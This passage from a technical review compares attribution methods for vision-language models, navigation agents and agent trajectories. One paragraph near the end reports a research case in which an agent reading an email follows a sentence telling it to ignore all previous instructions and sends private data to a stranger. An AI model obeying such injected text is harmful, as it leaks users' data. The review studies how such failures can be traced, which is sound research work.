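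They also compared the method with integrated gradients by hiding pixels. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, in steps up to 90% of the image, and measured the perplexity of the correct text, which rises as the text becomes less probable. They divided this by the perplexity with the intact image and took the area under the curve. Then they repeated the test with the lowest-scoring pixels first. A good heatmap gives a large area in the first case and a small one in the second, while an uninformative heatmap gives about the same area in both. The results on photographs from ImageNet were:

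| Model | Integrated gradients, highest first | Integrated gradients, lowest first | DEX-AR, highest first | DEX-AR, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.63 | 1.52 | 2.31 | 0.96 |
| BakLLaVA | 13.50 | 12.77 | 18.10 | 2.48 |
| PaliGemma | 1.86 | 1.48 | 2.71 | 0.90 |
| Florence-2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

For LLaVA-1.5 and BakLLaVA, hiding the pixels with the lowest integrated-gradients scores did nearly as much damage as hiding those with the highest. This casts doubt on any second pass that relies on integrated gradients, although the result could depend on the baseline and the number of steps.

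The figures for Florence-2 are harder to interpret. The area would be 0.9 if hiding pixels had no effect, and all four values are below that. So hiding most of the image made the correct text slightly more probable on average, whichever pixels were hidden first. A test in which the image hardly matters can't show which heatmap is better. On a set of questions about images, the gap between the two orders of hiding pixels was only 0.02 for both methods.

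The evidence for DEX-AR on Florence-2 therefore comes mainly from its overlap with hand-drawn outlines. The overlap was 32.5%, compared with 26.6% for the next best method, but Bousselham and colleagues did not include integrated gradients in this comparison. They also chose the threshold that gave the best overlap for each image, which requires having the outlines. Only 24% of the heatmap's total intensity fell on the labelled objects.

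Of the three methods, DEX-AR would be the easiest to add to VIPER, because Bousselham and colleagues have already adapted it to Florence-2's encoder and decoder. It takes 0.71 seconds per image, while they report 8.2 seconds for integrated gradients in one comparison and 3.25 seconds in another. Its word weight would also let VIPER omit the box for a word that came mainly from the text. Like Token Activation Map, it does not satisfy completeness.

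### EAGLE

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, take a different approach from both gradients and internal maps. They are a different group from Chen, Lundberg and Lee, and they presented their method, EAGLE, at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. EAGLE hides parts of the image and measures the probability of the chosen word:

1. Divide the image into pieces that follow visible edges, for example 64 of them.
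2. For a set of pieces, measure the word's probability when only those pieces are visible.
3. Hide those pieces, show the rest, and measure how far the probability falls short of 1.
4. Add the two results. A high sum means the pieces are both sufficient for the word and necessary for it.
5. Starting from an empty set, keep adding the piece that gives the highest sum until all the pieces are in order.

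The earlier words stay fixed throughout, which avoids the problem that Li and colleagues raised about changing text.

Chen and colleagues tested how often the hottest point of the map fell inside the named object's box. They included iGOS++, which uses integrated gradients to optimise a mask over the image:

| Model | Token Activation Map | iGOS++ | EAGLE | Time for EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 18% | 66% | 81% | 283 s |
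| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 54% | 67% | 78% | 436 s |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 58% | 58% | 81% | 377 s |

EAGLE also did best when Chen and colleagues revealed or hid regions in order of importance and measured the word's probability. This result is weaker evidence, because EAGLE chooses its regions by almost the same measure. The pointing test is better evidence, since EAGLE's search doesn't use the object boxes.

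The low figure for Token Activation Map on LLaVA-1.5 conflicts with Li and colleagues' own results, where the method's overlap for objects was about the same on LLaVA-1.5 7B (27.7%) as on Qwen2-VL-2B (27.4%). The measures differ, since a map with one misplaced peak fails the pointing test but loses little overlap. The two groups may also have run the method differently.

EAGLE also outputs a score that separates image evidence from language habit. Chen and colleagues reveal the pieces in the order found by the search and record the word's probability after each one. They then add up how far each probability is above the lowest. If a word has the same probability throughout, its score is zero, and they conclude that it came from habit.

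The pseudocode in the supplement to *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* instead adds up how far each probability lies below the highest one. The two versions can rank words in opposite orders. Here are four made-up words in an image with four pieces:

| Word | Probability with no image | Probability after each piece | Score in the main text | Score in the supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
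| wall | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| fridge | 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| egg | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| key | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Both versions give "fridge" the same score as "wall", even though "fridge" depends entirely on the image. The first piece is enough to make "fridge" probable, and neither formula includes the word's probability with no image. This could happen in practice, because the search is designed to put the most informative piece first. Including the blank image as a starting point would fix the problem.

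In VIPER, EAGLE would replace the heatmap with a ranking of image pieces, and the watershed step might become unnecessary because the pieces already follow edges. A corrected habit score could remove words that don't depend on the image. The main obstacle is that EAGLE takes several minutes per word. Chen and colleagues report on the project page that stopping the search early and using a sliding window make EAGLE about 20 times faster. Small objects could also be a problem, since with 64 pieces, a single piece may contain both an egg and part of the counter.

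EAGLE could also help with words missing from the description. VIPER's second pass can't trace the egg that Florence-2 left out, because there is no word to start from. Chen and colleagues studied similar errors with questions such as "Is there a spoon in the image?", using the correct answer as the target. InternVL3.5 wrongly answered no, but its answer changed when they hid the head of a fork that overlapped the spoon. PRISM's questions have the same form, so this analysis would apply to them directly.

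### Searching through both models at once

EAGLE needs only the probability of an output, so a researcher could use the action's probability instead of a word's. For each partly hidden image, Florence-2 would write a new description, and Mistral-7B would compute the action's probability from it. This would measure a region's effect on the action through whatever words the region changes, without passing a gradient through the text or relying on the assumptions of the weighted calculation.

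Ordering 64 pieces involves 2,080 candidate sets, and each set needs two images, one with only those pieces visible and one with them hidden. At about two seconds for a description and a choice of action, the 4,160 images needed for a single decision would take more than two hours to process.

Hiding one piece of the image at a time would need only 64 descriptions and take about two minutes. Like deleting single words, it would miss objects that appear twice. The new descriptions may also differ in wording unrelated to the hidden piece, so the researcher should check how much hiding a piece of empty wall changes the action's probability.

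## Navigation agents that act on images directly: gradients against interventions

Many agents choose actions from camera images without first writing a scene description, so researchers can trace gradients from the action back to the image. Hiding part of the image is also simpler with these agents. Researchers have compared the two methods most directly on navigation agents, which follow instructions such as "go down the stairs and turn right" through a simulated building.

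### Shares for the image, the instruction and the last action

In an early study, *MAEA*, Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2023) studied how much each type of input contributed to the decisions of four agents trained on ALFRED, the set of household tasks on which ALFWorld is based. Each agent receives the current image, a written instruction and its own previous action. Separate parts of the network process these inputs, and a fusion layer combines the results.

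Jain and colleagues applied gradient times input, a one-step form of integrated gradients, to the features entering the fusion layer, with the chosen action's probability as the target. For each of the three types of input, they squared the scores, added them up and took the square root. They then converted the results into percentages.

The original ALFRED agent and HiTUT, the most successful of the four, had fairly balanced shares, with some preference for the image. MOCA slightly favoured the instruction, and the Episodic Transformer strongly favoured the image. Jain and colleagues also computed the shares for untrained copies, to separate the effect of a network's design from that of its training. They observe that agents with more balanced shares before training performed better afterwards, but this is weak evidence of a link because there were only four agents and they differ in many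 other ways.

They also tracked which part of the instruction mattered by averaging the relative positions of its words, weighted by attribution. If the ninth word of a ten-word instruction gets all the attribution, the value is 0.9. The value should rise as the agent works through its instruction. It rose for MOCA, but not for the original agent or the Episodic Transformer.

The percentages depend on how many features each input has. If the image has 400 features with an attribution of 0.1 each and the instruction has 100 such features, the image's total is 2 and the instruction's is 1. Jain and colleagues wanted their measure to reflect these feature counts, which are part of a network's design. Squaring the attributions also removes their signs, so a large share for the image doesn't mean that removing the image would change the action most.

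### Masking regions and measuring the change in movement

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, which they presented at ICML, measured such changes directly. They studied a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, which takes images and an instruction and outputs movements. Their Interventional Significance Score works as follows:

1. Give the model the real camera images and record the movement it outputs.
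2. Divide the image into a 7-by-7 grid and blur a random selection of cells.
3. Run the model again and compute the squared difference between the two movements.
4. Credit this difference to every blurred cell.
5. Repeat with 100 random masks and average each cell's credits.

Let $a^*$ be the original movement and $a_k$ the movement under mask $k$. Let $m_k(i)$ be 0 if mask $k$ blurs cell $i$ and 1 if it doesn't, and let $p$ be the probability that a cell stays clear. With $N$ masks, the score is

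$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big(1 - m_k(i)\big)\, \lVert a_k - a^* \rVert^2$$

Zhang and colleagues set $p$ to 0.3, so a mask blurs about 70% of the image. (Their table of settings calls 0.3 the masking ratio, which would mean 30%.)

A cell's score includes the effects of other cells that the same masks blur. Suppose one cell shows the cup that the robot has to grasp, blurring it always produces a squared difference of 1, and no other cell matters. The cup's score is 1, but a cell of bare wall scores 0.7, because 70% of the masks that blur the wall also blur the cup. Subtracting the average over all masks, here 0.7, leaves 0.3 for the cup and 0 for the wall. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this subtraction doesn't affect the ranking. But unlike integrated gradients, the raw scores are not shares of a total.

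The paper also defines a Nuisance Mass Ratio, the proportion of the highest-scoring pixels that fall on irrelevant parts of the scene, such as walls, reflections and unrelated objects. The simulator supplies the outlines of these parts. The robot's own arm counts as relevant.

In tests on 41 tasks, the robot model π0.5 succeeded in 59% of attempts at the 18 tasks it had trained on and 24% of attempts at the other 23. Tasks with a higher Nuisance Mass Ratio tended to have lower success rates. The correlation was −0.77 when the ratio covered the top 10% of pixels, the strongest result among the five cut-offs tested.

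Zhang and colleagues say the ratio predicts how well the model generalises, but the correlation mixes familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Unfamiliar tasks could cause both more failures and more scattered scores, even if attention to the background did not cause the failures. A correlation within the unfamiliar tasks alone would be more convincing.

In another test, they altered irrelevant regions in 1,000 episodes and checked whether the heatmap changed more when the movement changed more. For three kinds of alteration, the correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for their method, compared with 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for heatmaps based on the model's attention. This test favours their method because the method is also built from changes in movement, and one of the alterations uses the same random blurring. They did not include integrated gradients in the comparison.

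### Two hundred decision points

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on four navigation agents: CorrectNav, AwareVLN, DualVLN and NaVILA. Each agent receives an instruction, the current image and selected earlier images, and plans its next few moves, each of which is forward, left, right or stop. AwareVLN sometimes writes out its reasoning, and DualVLN uses a second network to turn its vision-language model's output into a path.

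For integrated gradients, the target score is the mean log-probability of the $n$ output tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$:

$$F = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(y_j \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the agent's full input. The score is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. When AwareVLN writes out its reasoning, averaging over the whole output would make the target depend mostly on the reasoning rather than the moves.

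Makowski and colleagues computed the interventional score by comparing the agent's position and direction after each planned move, with and without the masked regions. Integrated gradients instead explains the probability of an action. If blurring a door makes "forward" less probable but the agent still moves forward, the interventional score shows no effect.

Makowski and colleagues then marked the regions they considered important for the next move at 200 decision points. The table shows what proportion of each heatmap's highest-scoring pixels fell inside those regions:

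| Agent | Method | Top 1% | Top 10% | Top 30% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | Interventions | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| CorrectNav | Integrated gradients | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| AwareVLN | Interventions | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| AwareVLN | Integrated gradients | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| DualVLN | Interventions | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| DualVLN | Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
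| NaVILA | Interventions | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| NaVILA | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Interventions did clearly better than integrated gradients at the top 1% cut-off for three agents. For NaVILA, the two methods were about equal at the top 1%, and integrated gradients did slightly better at all other cut-offs.

These precision figures are hard to judge because Makowski and colleagues don't report how much of the image was marked. A random heatmap would have about the same precision at every cut-off, equal to the marked share of the image. The precision of the gradient heatmaps for DualVLN is almost as constant, falling only from 0.42 to 0.40. The precision of the interventional heatmaps for CorrectNav falls from 0.66 to 0.36, so their peaks carry information about the marked regions.

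Makowski and colleagues suggest that the gradient heatmaps are diffuse because of vanishing gradients, which shrink on the long way back from the output to the pixels. This can't be the whole explanation, because if every gradient shrank by the same factor, the heatmap would keep its shape and precision. The partly corrupted inputs along the path could also add noise, as they did in the language models that Liu and colleagues examined. VIPER reports a similarly noisy heatmap for its image-input agent.

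Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026) show in *Explaining Navigation Decisions* that gradient heatmaps for NaVILA need not be diffuse. They multiply attention by its gradient in the middle layers of the language model, and adjust the result for the part of the instruction the agent is following. The gradient passes through fewer layers this way, which fits the vanishing-gradients explanation. But the method also avoids the corrupted inputs, so the result doesn't show whether vanishing gradients or corrupted inputs cause diffuse heatmaps.

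Makowski and colleagues also tried Token Activation Map, which subtracts the influence of earlier words from a word's heatmap. Judging by eye, they found that it located "stairs" and "door" well but gave scattered results for "move forward", which doesn't correspond to a single place in the image. Yao and colleagues measured the method's performance on NaVILA's actions and found that only 7% of the highlighted area matched objects relevant to the instruction. The heatmaps were also 96.8% similar across stages of the instruction.

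### Plausible and faithful heatmaps

A heatmap is plausible if it highlights what people consider relevant, and faithful if it highlights what the model used. The test with marked regions measures plausibility. Suppose an agent has learned to find stairs by following a carpet. A faithful heatmap would highlight the carpet and score badly if people had marked the stairs. A method that always highlighted stairs would score well regardless of what the agent used. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) makes the same distinction for image classifiers.

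Low precision can mean that the heatmap is wrong or that the agent relies on something unexpected. Makowski and colleagues conclude from precisions of roughly 40–60% that the agents are about as sensitive to irrelevant cues as to relevant ones. This conclusion assumes that the heatmaps are faithful, but comparing them with the marked regions can't establish that.

An older experiment with text shows how far gradients and interventions can diverge. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2023), Chen, Yang and colleagues, a different group from EAGLE's, studied two earlier navigation agents. They deleted words from the instruction, or replaced them with placeholder tokens, and checked whether the agent's next move changed. They edited the instruction at the start of the route, because the agent might otherwise retain information from a word it had already processed.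 They then forced the agent along its original path up to the step being tested.

In buildings new to the agents, removing the words that integrated gradients ranked highest changed 49.1% of one agent's decisions and 50.2% of the other's. Removing the same number of words chosen by people changed only 36.7% and 28.3%. Integrated gradients was a more faithful guide to the agents' decisions than human judgement about which words should matter. It was the best of six methods for the agent built on a transformer, the type of network that current language models use. For the other agent, it did about as well as gradient times input. Its poor precision on images is therefore not a reason to reject it for text.

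Yao and colleagues measured plausibility and faithfulness separately for images. For plausibility, they used the simulator's object labels, weighted by how relevant each object was to the instruction. For faithfulness, they masked the highlighted region, measured how far the log-probability of the chosen action fell, and subtracted the average fall for random masks. On NaVILA, with instructions from the RxR dataset, they found:

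| Method | Plausibility (precision) | Faithfulness (corrected fall) |
|---|---|---|
| Token Activation Map | 6.2% | 0.233 |
| DEX-AR | 7.0% | 0.211 |
| GradCAM | 28.6% | 0.278 |
| Yao and colleagues | 42.4% | 0.285 |

GradCAM, an older method, weights a network's internal image features by their gradients. Yao and colleagues' method gives far more plausible explanations than GradCAM, but they are hardly more faithful except on the R2R dataset, where the method scored 0.320 for faithfulness against GradCAM's 0.177. A gain in plausibility can therefore come with a large gain in faithfulness or almost none.

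Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?*, tested eight agents at 7,228 moments when an object named in the instruction, such as a black chair, was in view. They covered the object with the average colour of the rest of the image, then did the same to an area of identical shape elsewhere. The agents responded reliably more to the loss of the object than to the other edit in only 6 of 23 configurations of agent, output type and edited images.

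Sun and colleagues also computed heatmaps by multiplying attention by gradients. The correlation between a heatmap's focus on the object and the extra effect of removing that object was between 0.016 and 0.182, with a median of 0.047. So a heatmap centred on the chair is a very poor guide to whether the chair mattered more than a patch of wall. They did not test integrated gradients, so its correlation could be higher. They also warn that a weak response doesn't prove the agent ignored the object, because the fill leaves the object's outline visible.

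### Deleting words from the instruction

Makowski and colleagues applied the interventional score to text by deleting groups of one, three or five words from the instruction. They did this for 100 samples, after marking the part of the instruction that applied to the next move:

| Agent | Top-scoring word in the marked part | No deletion changed the action |
|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 50.9% | 32.4% |
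| AwareVLN | 41.7% | 48.1% |
| DualVLN | 40.7% | 20.4% |
| NaVILA | 34.3% | 2.8% |

For AwareVLN, almost half of the samples have no ranking of words because every score is zero. Makowski and colleagues say the agent can infer the missing words from their context. It could also have been relying on the images in those samples, and deleting words doesn't show which explanation is right.

The zeros also affect the comparison of agents. Makowski and colleagues don't say how they counted them, but the percentages fit only if those samples stayed in the total. If those samples counted as misses, the top word was in the marked part in about 80% of AwareVLN's remaining samples, compared with 75% for CorrectNav, 51% for DualVLN and 35% for NaVILA. AwareVLN would then rank first instead of second.

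Almost any set of deletions changed NaVILA's action at least once. Makowski and colleagues take this as a sign that NaVILA depends heavily on the part of the instruction it is currently following. But its top word fell outside that part two-thirds of the time, which is hard to reconcile with their interpretation. NaVILA may instead be sensitive to any deletion, and deleting words from an irrelevant sentence would have been a useful control.

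### Where interventions mislead

A masked image is often unlike any of the model's training images, so the model may react to the mask rather than to the loss of information. In a medical example from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), masking unimportant parts of a scan pushed a classifier towards "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. The random masks of Yao and colleagues and the same-shaped areas of Sun and colleagues help correct for this. A blurred area looks more natural than a grey patch, but blurring may remove too little information, since a blurred doorway can still be recognisable.

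Redundant cues can also hide a real dependence, as when a description mentions an egg twice. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that removing certain components of a neural network one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1%, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8%.

For a navigation agent, suppose a doorway appears both in the current image and in an earlier image in memory. The agent turns left if it can see either one. With strengths $a$ and $b$ for the two views, let the score for turning left be $a + b - ab$, which is 1 if at least one view is present. The methods then give:

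| Region | Blurred alone | Random masks blurring 70% | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway in the current image | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Doorway in the earlier image | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Bare wall | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |

The doorway appears in both the current image and the agent's memory, so blurring one view at a time misses it completely. Random masks detect it because they often blur both views, but only if they cover the memory as well as the current image. Integrated gradients divides the credit equally between the two views, which is an advantage when cues are redundant.

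Interventional scores can also be misleading when several actions are equally good. If an agent can pass a table on either side, a slight blur might switch it from left to right. The score would be large although the change doesn't matter. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their score assumes a single dominant course of action. They also note that using 100 masks takes 5.2 seconds per decision, compared with 0.08 seconds for running the model once. Yao and colleagues add that the amount of computation grows in navigation, where the evidence is spread over many earlier images.

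### Blurring the memory

Makowski and colleagues also blurred the agents' stored images, starting with the oldest. They first moved each agent along the correct route and measured how much the blurring changed its planned moves. For CorrectNav and DualVLN, the planned moves changed more further along the route and as the blurring covered more of the stored images. These effects were weaker for AwareVLN and NaVILA.

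They then let the agents navigate for themselves with part of the memory blurred:

| Agent | Success, nothing blurred | 50% blurred | 70% blurred | 90% blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56.0% | 50.0% | 47.8% | 35.8% |
| DualVLN | 48.5% | 44.0% | 30.6% | 21.6% |
| AwareVLN | 58.2% | 49.3% | 32.8% | 15.7% |
| NaVILA | 50.0% | 48.5% | 32.8% | 14.2% |

CorrectNav's moves had changed considerably on the fixed route, but it coped best when it navigated for itself. AwareVLN's moves had changed less, yet its success rate fell the most. Makowski and colleagues conclude that sensitivity has no apparent correlation with success, and that success depends on whether an agent can recover using its other inputs.

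The comparison between CorrectNav and AwareVLN is unreliable because CorrectNav plans three or four moves at a time and AwareVLN one to three, and Makowski and colleagues say that scores from the two kinds of agent aren't directly comparable. AwareVLN and NaVILA are a fairer pair. AwareVLN was less sensitive than NaVILA, but with 90% of the memory blurred, both kept a little over a quarter of their original success rate. These results show that low sensitivity doesn't guarantee robustness, but four agents are too few to show that the two are unrelated.

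Rerunning the whole task with parts of the input removed is a more direct way to find out what success depends on. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) did this for robot models, and the resulting rankings were more accurate than changes in the next action at identifying the information that success depended on.

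## What the explanation of one decision leaves out of a trajectory

A change that barely affects an agent's next move can still ruin its attempt at the task, as the experiments with blurred memory showed. A change that greatly affects the next move can also leave the outcome intact. VIPER highlights words to explain a single action, but even heating an egg takes several actions. The supplement to the VIPER paper prints steps from three attempts, with the scene description and action at each step, and these show what an explanation of one action would miss.

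### The same description, two different actions

In the successful attempt, the agent has to put a hot egg on the countertop:

| Step | Main objects in the description | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sink, tap, bowl, apple | Go to garbage can 1 |
| 1 | Kettle, eggs, vegetables, spoon, fork | Take egg 1 from garbage can 1 |
| 2 | Eggs, vegetables, spoon | Go to microwave 1 |
| 3 | Microwave, egg | Heat egg 1 with microwave 1 |
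| 4 | Microwave, egg | Go to countertop 2 |
| 5 | Egg, sink, apple, key | Put egg 1 on countertop 2 |

The descriptions at steps 3 and 4 are identical. The prompts differ only in the list of past actions, which at step 4 also includes "heat egg 1 with microwave 1". Aissi and colleagues score only the description, so if "egg" and "microwave" scored highly at both steps, a reader would see the same two words highlighted as the reason for heating the egg and for walking away from the microwave.

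To explain what changed between the two steps, a researcher could use the step 4 prompt as the input and the step 3 prompt as the baseline, with padding tokens in place of the missing line. The goal and the description are the same in both prompts, so they get zero attribution, and the new line gets the whole change in the score for "go to countertop 2". This comparison would be more useful for steps that differ in several lines, since with only one new line the result is obvious in advance.

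The agent goes to a garbage can at step 0 and a microwave at step 2, and the description mentions neither. It probably goes to the microwave because the goal contains the word "hot" and it has already taken the egg. Integrated gradients could check this if the researcher scored the whole prompt. The trip to the garbage can is harder to explain, because the agent has not acted yet and the goal doesn't mention a garbage can either. The agent may have learned in training that garbage cans are worth searching. That habit would be in the model's weights, so scores for the words in the prompt would not reveal it.

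### How early actions shape later descriptions

In another attempt, the goal is to put a hot potato in the fridge. According to Aissi and colleagues, Florence-2 misses a potato on the table. The first description lists a tomato, a knife, a paper roll and "other objects". The agent takes a tomato at step 7, heats it at step 10, and later puts it in the fridge. Then it heats an apple and puts that in the fridge too.

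The description at step 10 mentions a tomato next to an oven. Integrated gradients would probably give "tomato" a high score, which would fairly explain that action. But the tomato is probably in view because the agent brought it there. Each action changes the next image, so later descriptions depend partly on the agent's earlier choices. An explanation of step 10 takes the description as given and leaves out how the agent came to be holding the tomato.

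The prompt also limits how far back an explanation can go. VIPER keeps up to five past actions but no past descriptions, so at step 10 the prompt contains the actions from steps 5 to 9 and nothing else from earlier in the attempt. The first description can affect step 10 only through the actions it led to, and no attribution method can score text that is no longer in the prompt. To go further back, a researcher would have to trace the heating to "take tomato 2", then explain that action from the prompt at step 7, and so on.

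### Why the agent acted and why it failed

In the third attempt, the agent fails to put a box on a dresser. Aissi and colleagues blame a reasoning error at the first step shown, where the description mentions a box on a sofa and the agent goes to the sofa. This diagnosis is doubtful, because in the egg attempt the agent went to the garbage can before taking the egg from it, so going to the sofa looks like a sensible way to get the box. In the next step shown, the agent takes a box, and it then goes to the dresser at step 16 and again at step 50. The attempt more likely failed because of what happened at the dresser, which the figure doesn't show.

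A high score for "box" at the first step could perfectly explain the move to the sofa without helping to explain the failure. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish between behaviour and outcome. Their example is a self-driving car that passes two junctions. The car loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for reaching the destination. A sign at each junction shows an arrow and a distance.

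At the first junction the arrow points right, but turning left leads to the destination by an equally long route. At the second junction the arrow points left, and turning right takes the car off the map. One version of the car follows the arrow if it can see it and otherwise turns at random. To find the arrow's effect at one junction, Beechey and colleagues hide it there but leave the other sign visible:

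| Junction | What is explained | Arrow visible | Arrow hidden | Credit for the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of the turn taken | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First | Expected points | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Second | Probability of the turn taken | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | Expected points | 9 | 4 | 5 |

The credits are Shapley values, but because this car ignores the distance, they equal the difference between the two columns. The arrow influences the car's behaviour equally at both junctions but affects the outcome only at the second.

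Beechey and colleagues also treat predictions of the outcome as a separate category. The distance on the sign doesn't affect what this car does, but it helps an observer estimate how many points the car will earn.

Integrated gradients over VIPER's descriptions explains the agent's behaviour but not the outcome. To explain the outcome, a researcher could delete "tomato" from the description at step 7, let the agent continue, and see whether it eventually finds the potato. If the agent samples its actions from their probabilities, the researcher would need many runs with and without the deletion. Integrated gradients can't be applied directly from the outcome back to the word, because the simulator gives no gradient for how an action changes the room.

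### Reasoning written before the action

VIPER's language model chooses an action without writing anything first. Many other agents write out their reasoning before they act, and that text can then receive most of the attribution, as it did in Ye and colleagues' tests.

Suppose an agent writes "The egg is cold, so I should heat it" and then heats the egg. That sentence gets 90% of the action's attribution, and the word "egg" in the scene description gets 10%. If 70% of the sentence's own attribution goes to "egg" and 30% to the goal, the total share for "egg" is 10% + 90% × 70% = 73%, and the goal's is 90% × 30% = 27%. An explanation of the action alone would give "egg" 10% and the goal nothing.

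*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) passes influence back through the generated tokens in this way, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) adds up direct and indirect paths in vision-language models. Multiplying the shares relies on the same unproven assumption as passing credit from VIPER's words to image regions.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the parts of a single written chain of reasoning affect the probability of later parts, for models whose internals are inaccessible. The number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of parts.

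*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) studies the same problem in long conversations between a user and an agent with tools. In one conversation, an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. An attribution method applied once to that sentence gives its highest score to the preceding message, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. The claim depends on an earlier message, in which the agent used the customer's health reason and a booking record to work out that the customer was eligible.

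Tokengeist finds such sources by repeating the attribution:

1. Score all earlier messages for their influence on the sentence, and keep the top three.
2. If one of these is a message from the user or the system, stop there.
3. If it is a tool's output, go to the agent's message that called the tool.
4. If the agent wrote it, score the messages before it in the same way and continue.

Across four models, a single pass found 11–38% of the original sources, while the repeated search found 82–94%. The repeated search would find more sources just by collecting more messages, but with the two strongest attention-based methods it also scored 23–44 points higher on a measure that penalises wrong links.

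These tests compare the results with annotations of where the information came from. Language models wrote the annotations, and people checked a sample. In one of the two datasets, GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's messages but other models computed the scores, so those results show where the information could be found rather than what influenced GPT-4.1.

### Agentic attribution

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, developed a method for whole trajectories, which they call agentic attribution. It looks for the reasons behind an action whether or not the task succeeded. It first finds the most influential components of a trajectory, such as a user's message, a tool's output or a retrieved memory, and then the most influential sentences within them:

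1. Split the trajectory into components $C_1, C_2, \dots$ in order of time.
2. Give the model only the first component and compute the log-probability of the action $a$ that the agent eventually took.
3. Add the components one at a time and compute the log-probability again after each.
4. Score each component by the increase when it appears:

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1})$$

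5. Take the components with the highest scores and score each of their sentences.

With made-up numbers, the move to the countertop in VIPER's egg attempt could look like this:

| Component added | Log-probability of "go to countertop 2" | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | −6.0 | |
| "Take egg 1" | −5.5 | 0.5 |
| Description with microwave and egg | −5.0 | 0.5 |
| "Heat egg 1" | −0.5 | 4.5 |

The gains add up to the total increase of 5.5, much like attributions that satisfy completeness. This method would identify the past action that VIPER's highlighting leaves out.

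The order in which words are added affects their credit, though. In the earlier example with a score of $2em + e$, integrated gradients gave 2 to "egg" and 1 to "microwave". Adding "egg" first gives 1 to "egg" and 2 to "microwave", while adding "microwave" first gives 3 to "egg" and nothing to "microwave". The word added second always gets the joint bonus. If the same information appears twice, the first mention tends to get the credit, which helps trace where the information came from.

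For the sentence scores, Qian and colleagues add two quantities. "Drop" is the fall in the action's log-probability when the sentence is missing, and "Hold" is the log-probability with only that sentence minus the log-probability with the full text. The full text's log-probability appears once with each sign, so it cancels. Writing $C_{\le i}$ for all the text up to and including the chosen component,

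$$\mathrm{Drop}(s) + \mathrm{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C_{\le i} \text{ without } s)$$

A sentence scores highly if the action is likely given that sentence alone and unlikely given everything else. This helps with repeated information, because each of two equivalent sentences makes the action likely by itself. However, a lone sentence is an unusual input for an agent's model.

Qian and colleagues built eight trajectories with Llama-3.1-70B. In one, a financial assistant told to be very frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component is an earlier message in which the user reports that an expensive laptop helped them earn $800. In another, an agent asked to read an email sends private data to a stranger. The method attributes this to the email's text, specifically to a sentence telling the agent to ignore all previous instructions.

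Five people then marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and Qian and colleagues kept only those that all five had marked. Drop and Hold together ranked one of these sentences first in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for deletion alone. These percentages match 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference may be only two cases. The test also measures agreement with human judgement rather than with what the model used, and it covers only the sentence scores. Computing gradient-based scores ran out of memory on the longer cases, which is a problem for integrated gradients too.

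Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, who are not the group behind EAGLE, tested the component scores on a much larger set of 1,351 trajectories. The incremental method ranked the labelled main cause first in 36.9% of cases, while deleting one component at a time did so in 53.7%. The results varied with the kind of action and with whether the cause came directly before it:

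| Action | Cause directly before: incremental | Cause directly before: deletion | Cause further back: incremental | Cause further back: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out the user's task | 100% | 100% | 47% | 12% |
| Unsafe | 41% | 85% | 30% | 37% |
| Refusal | 18% | 95% | 13% | 45% |

The two perfect scores mean little, because those cases typically had only two candidates, the system message and the user's instruction. Deletion was usually better, but it did very badly when an agent was carrying out a task from much earlier in the trajectory, possibly because later messages repeat the task, so deleting the original request changes little.

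Both methods did worse when the cause was further back, which is when they would be most useful. Some of the errors may be labeling errors, since language models produced the labels with human review, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some trajectories have more than one plausible cause.

### Query-conditioned attribution

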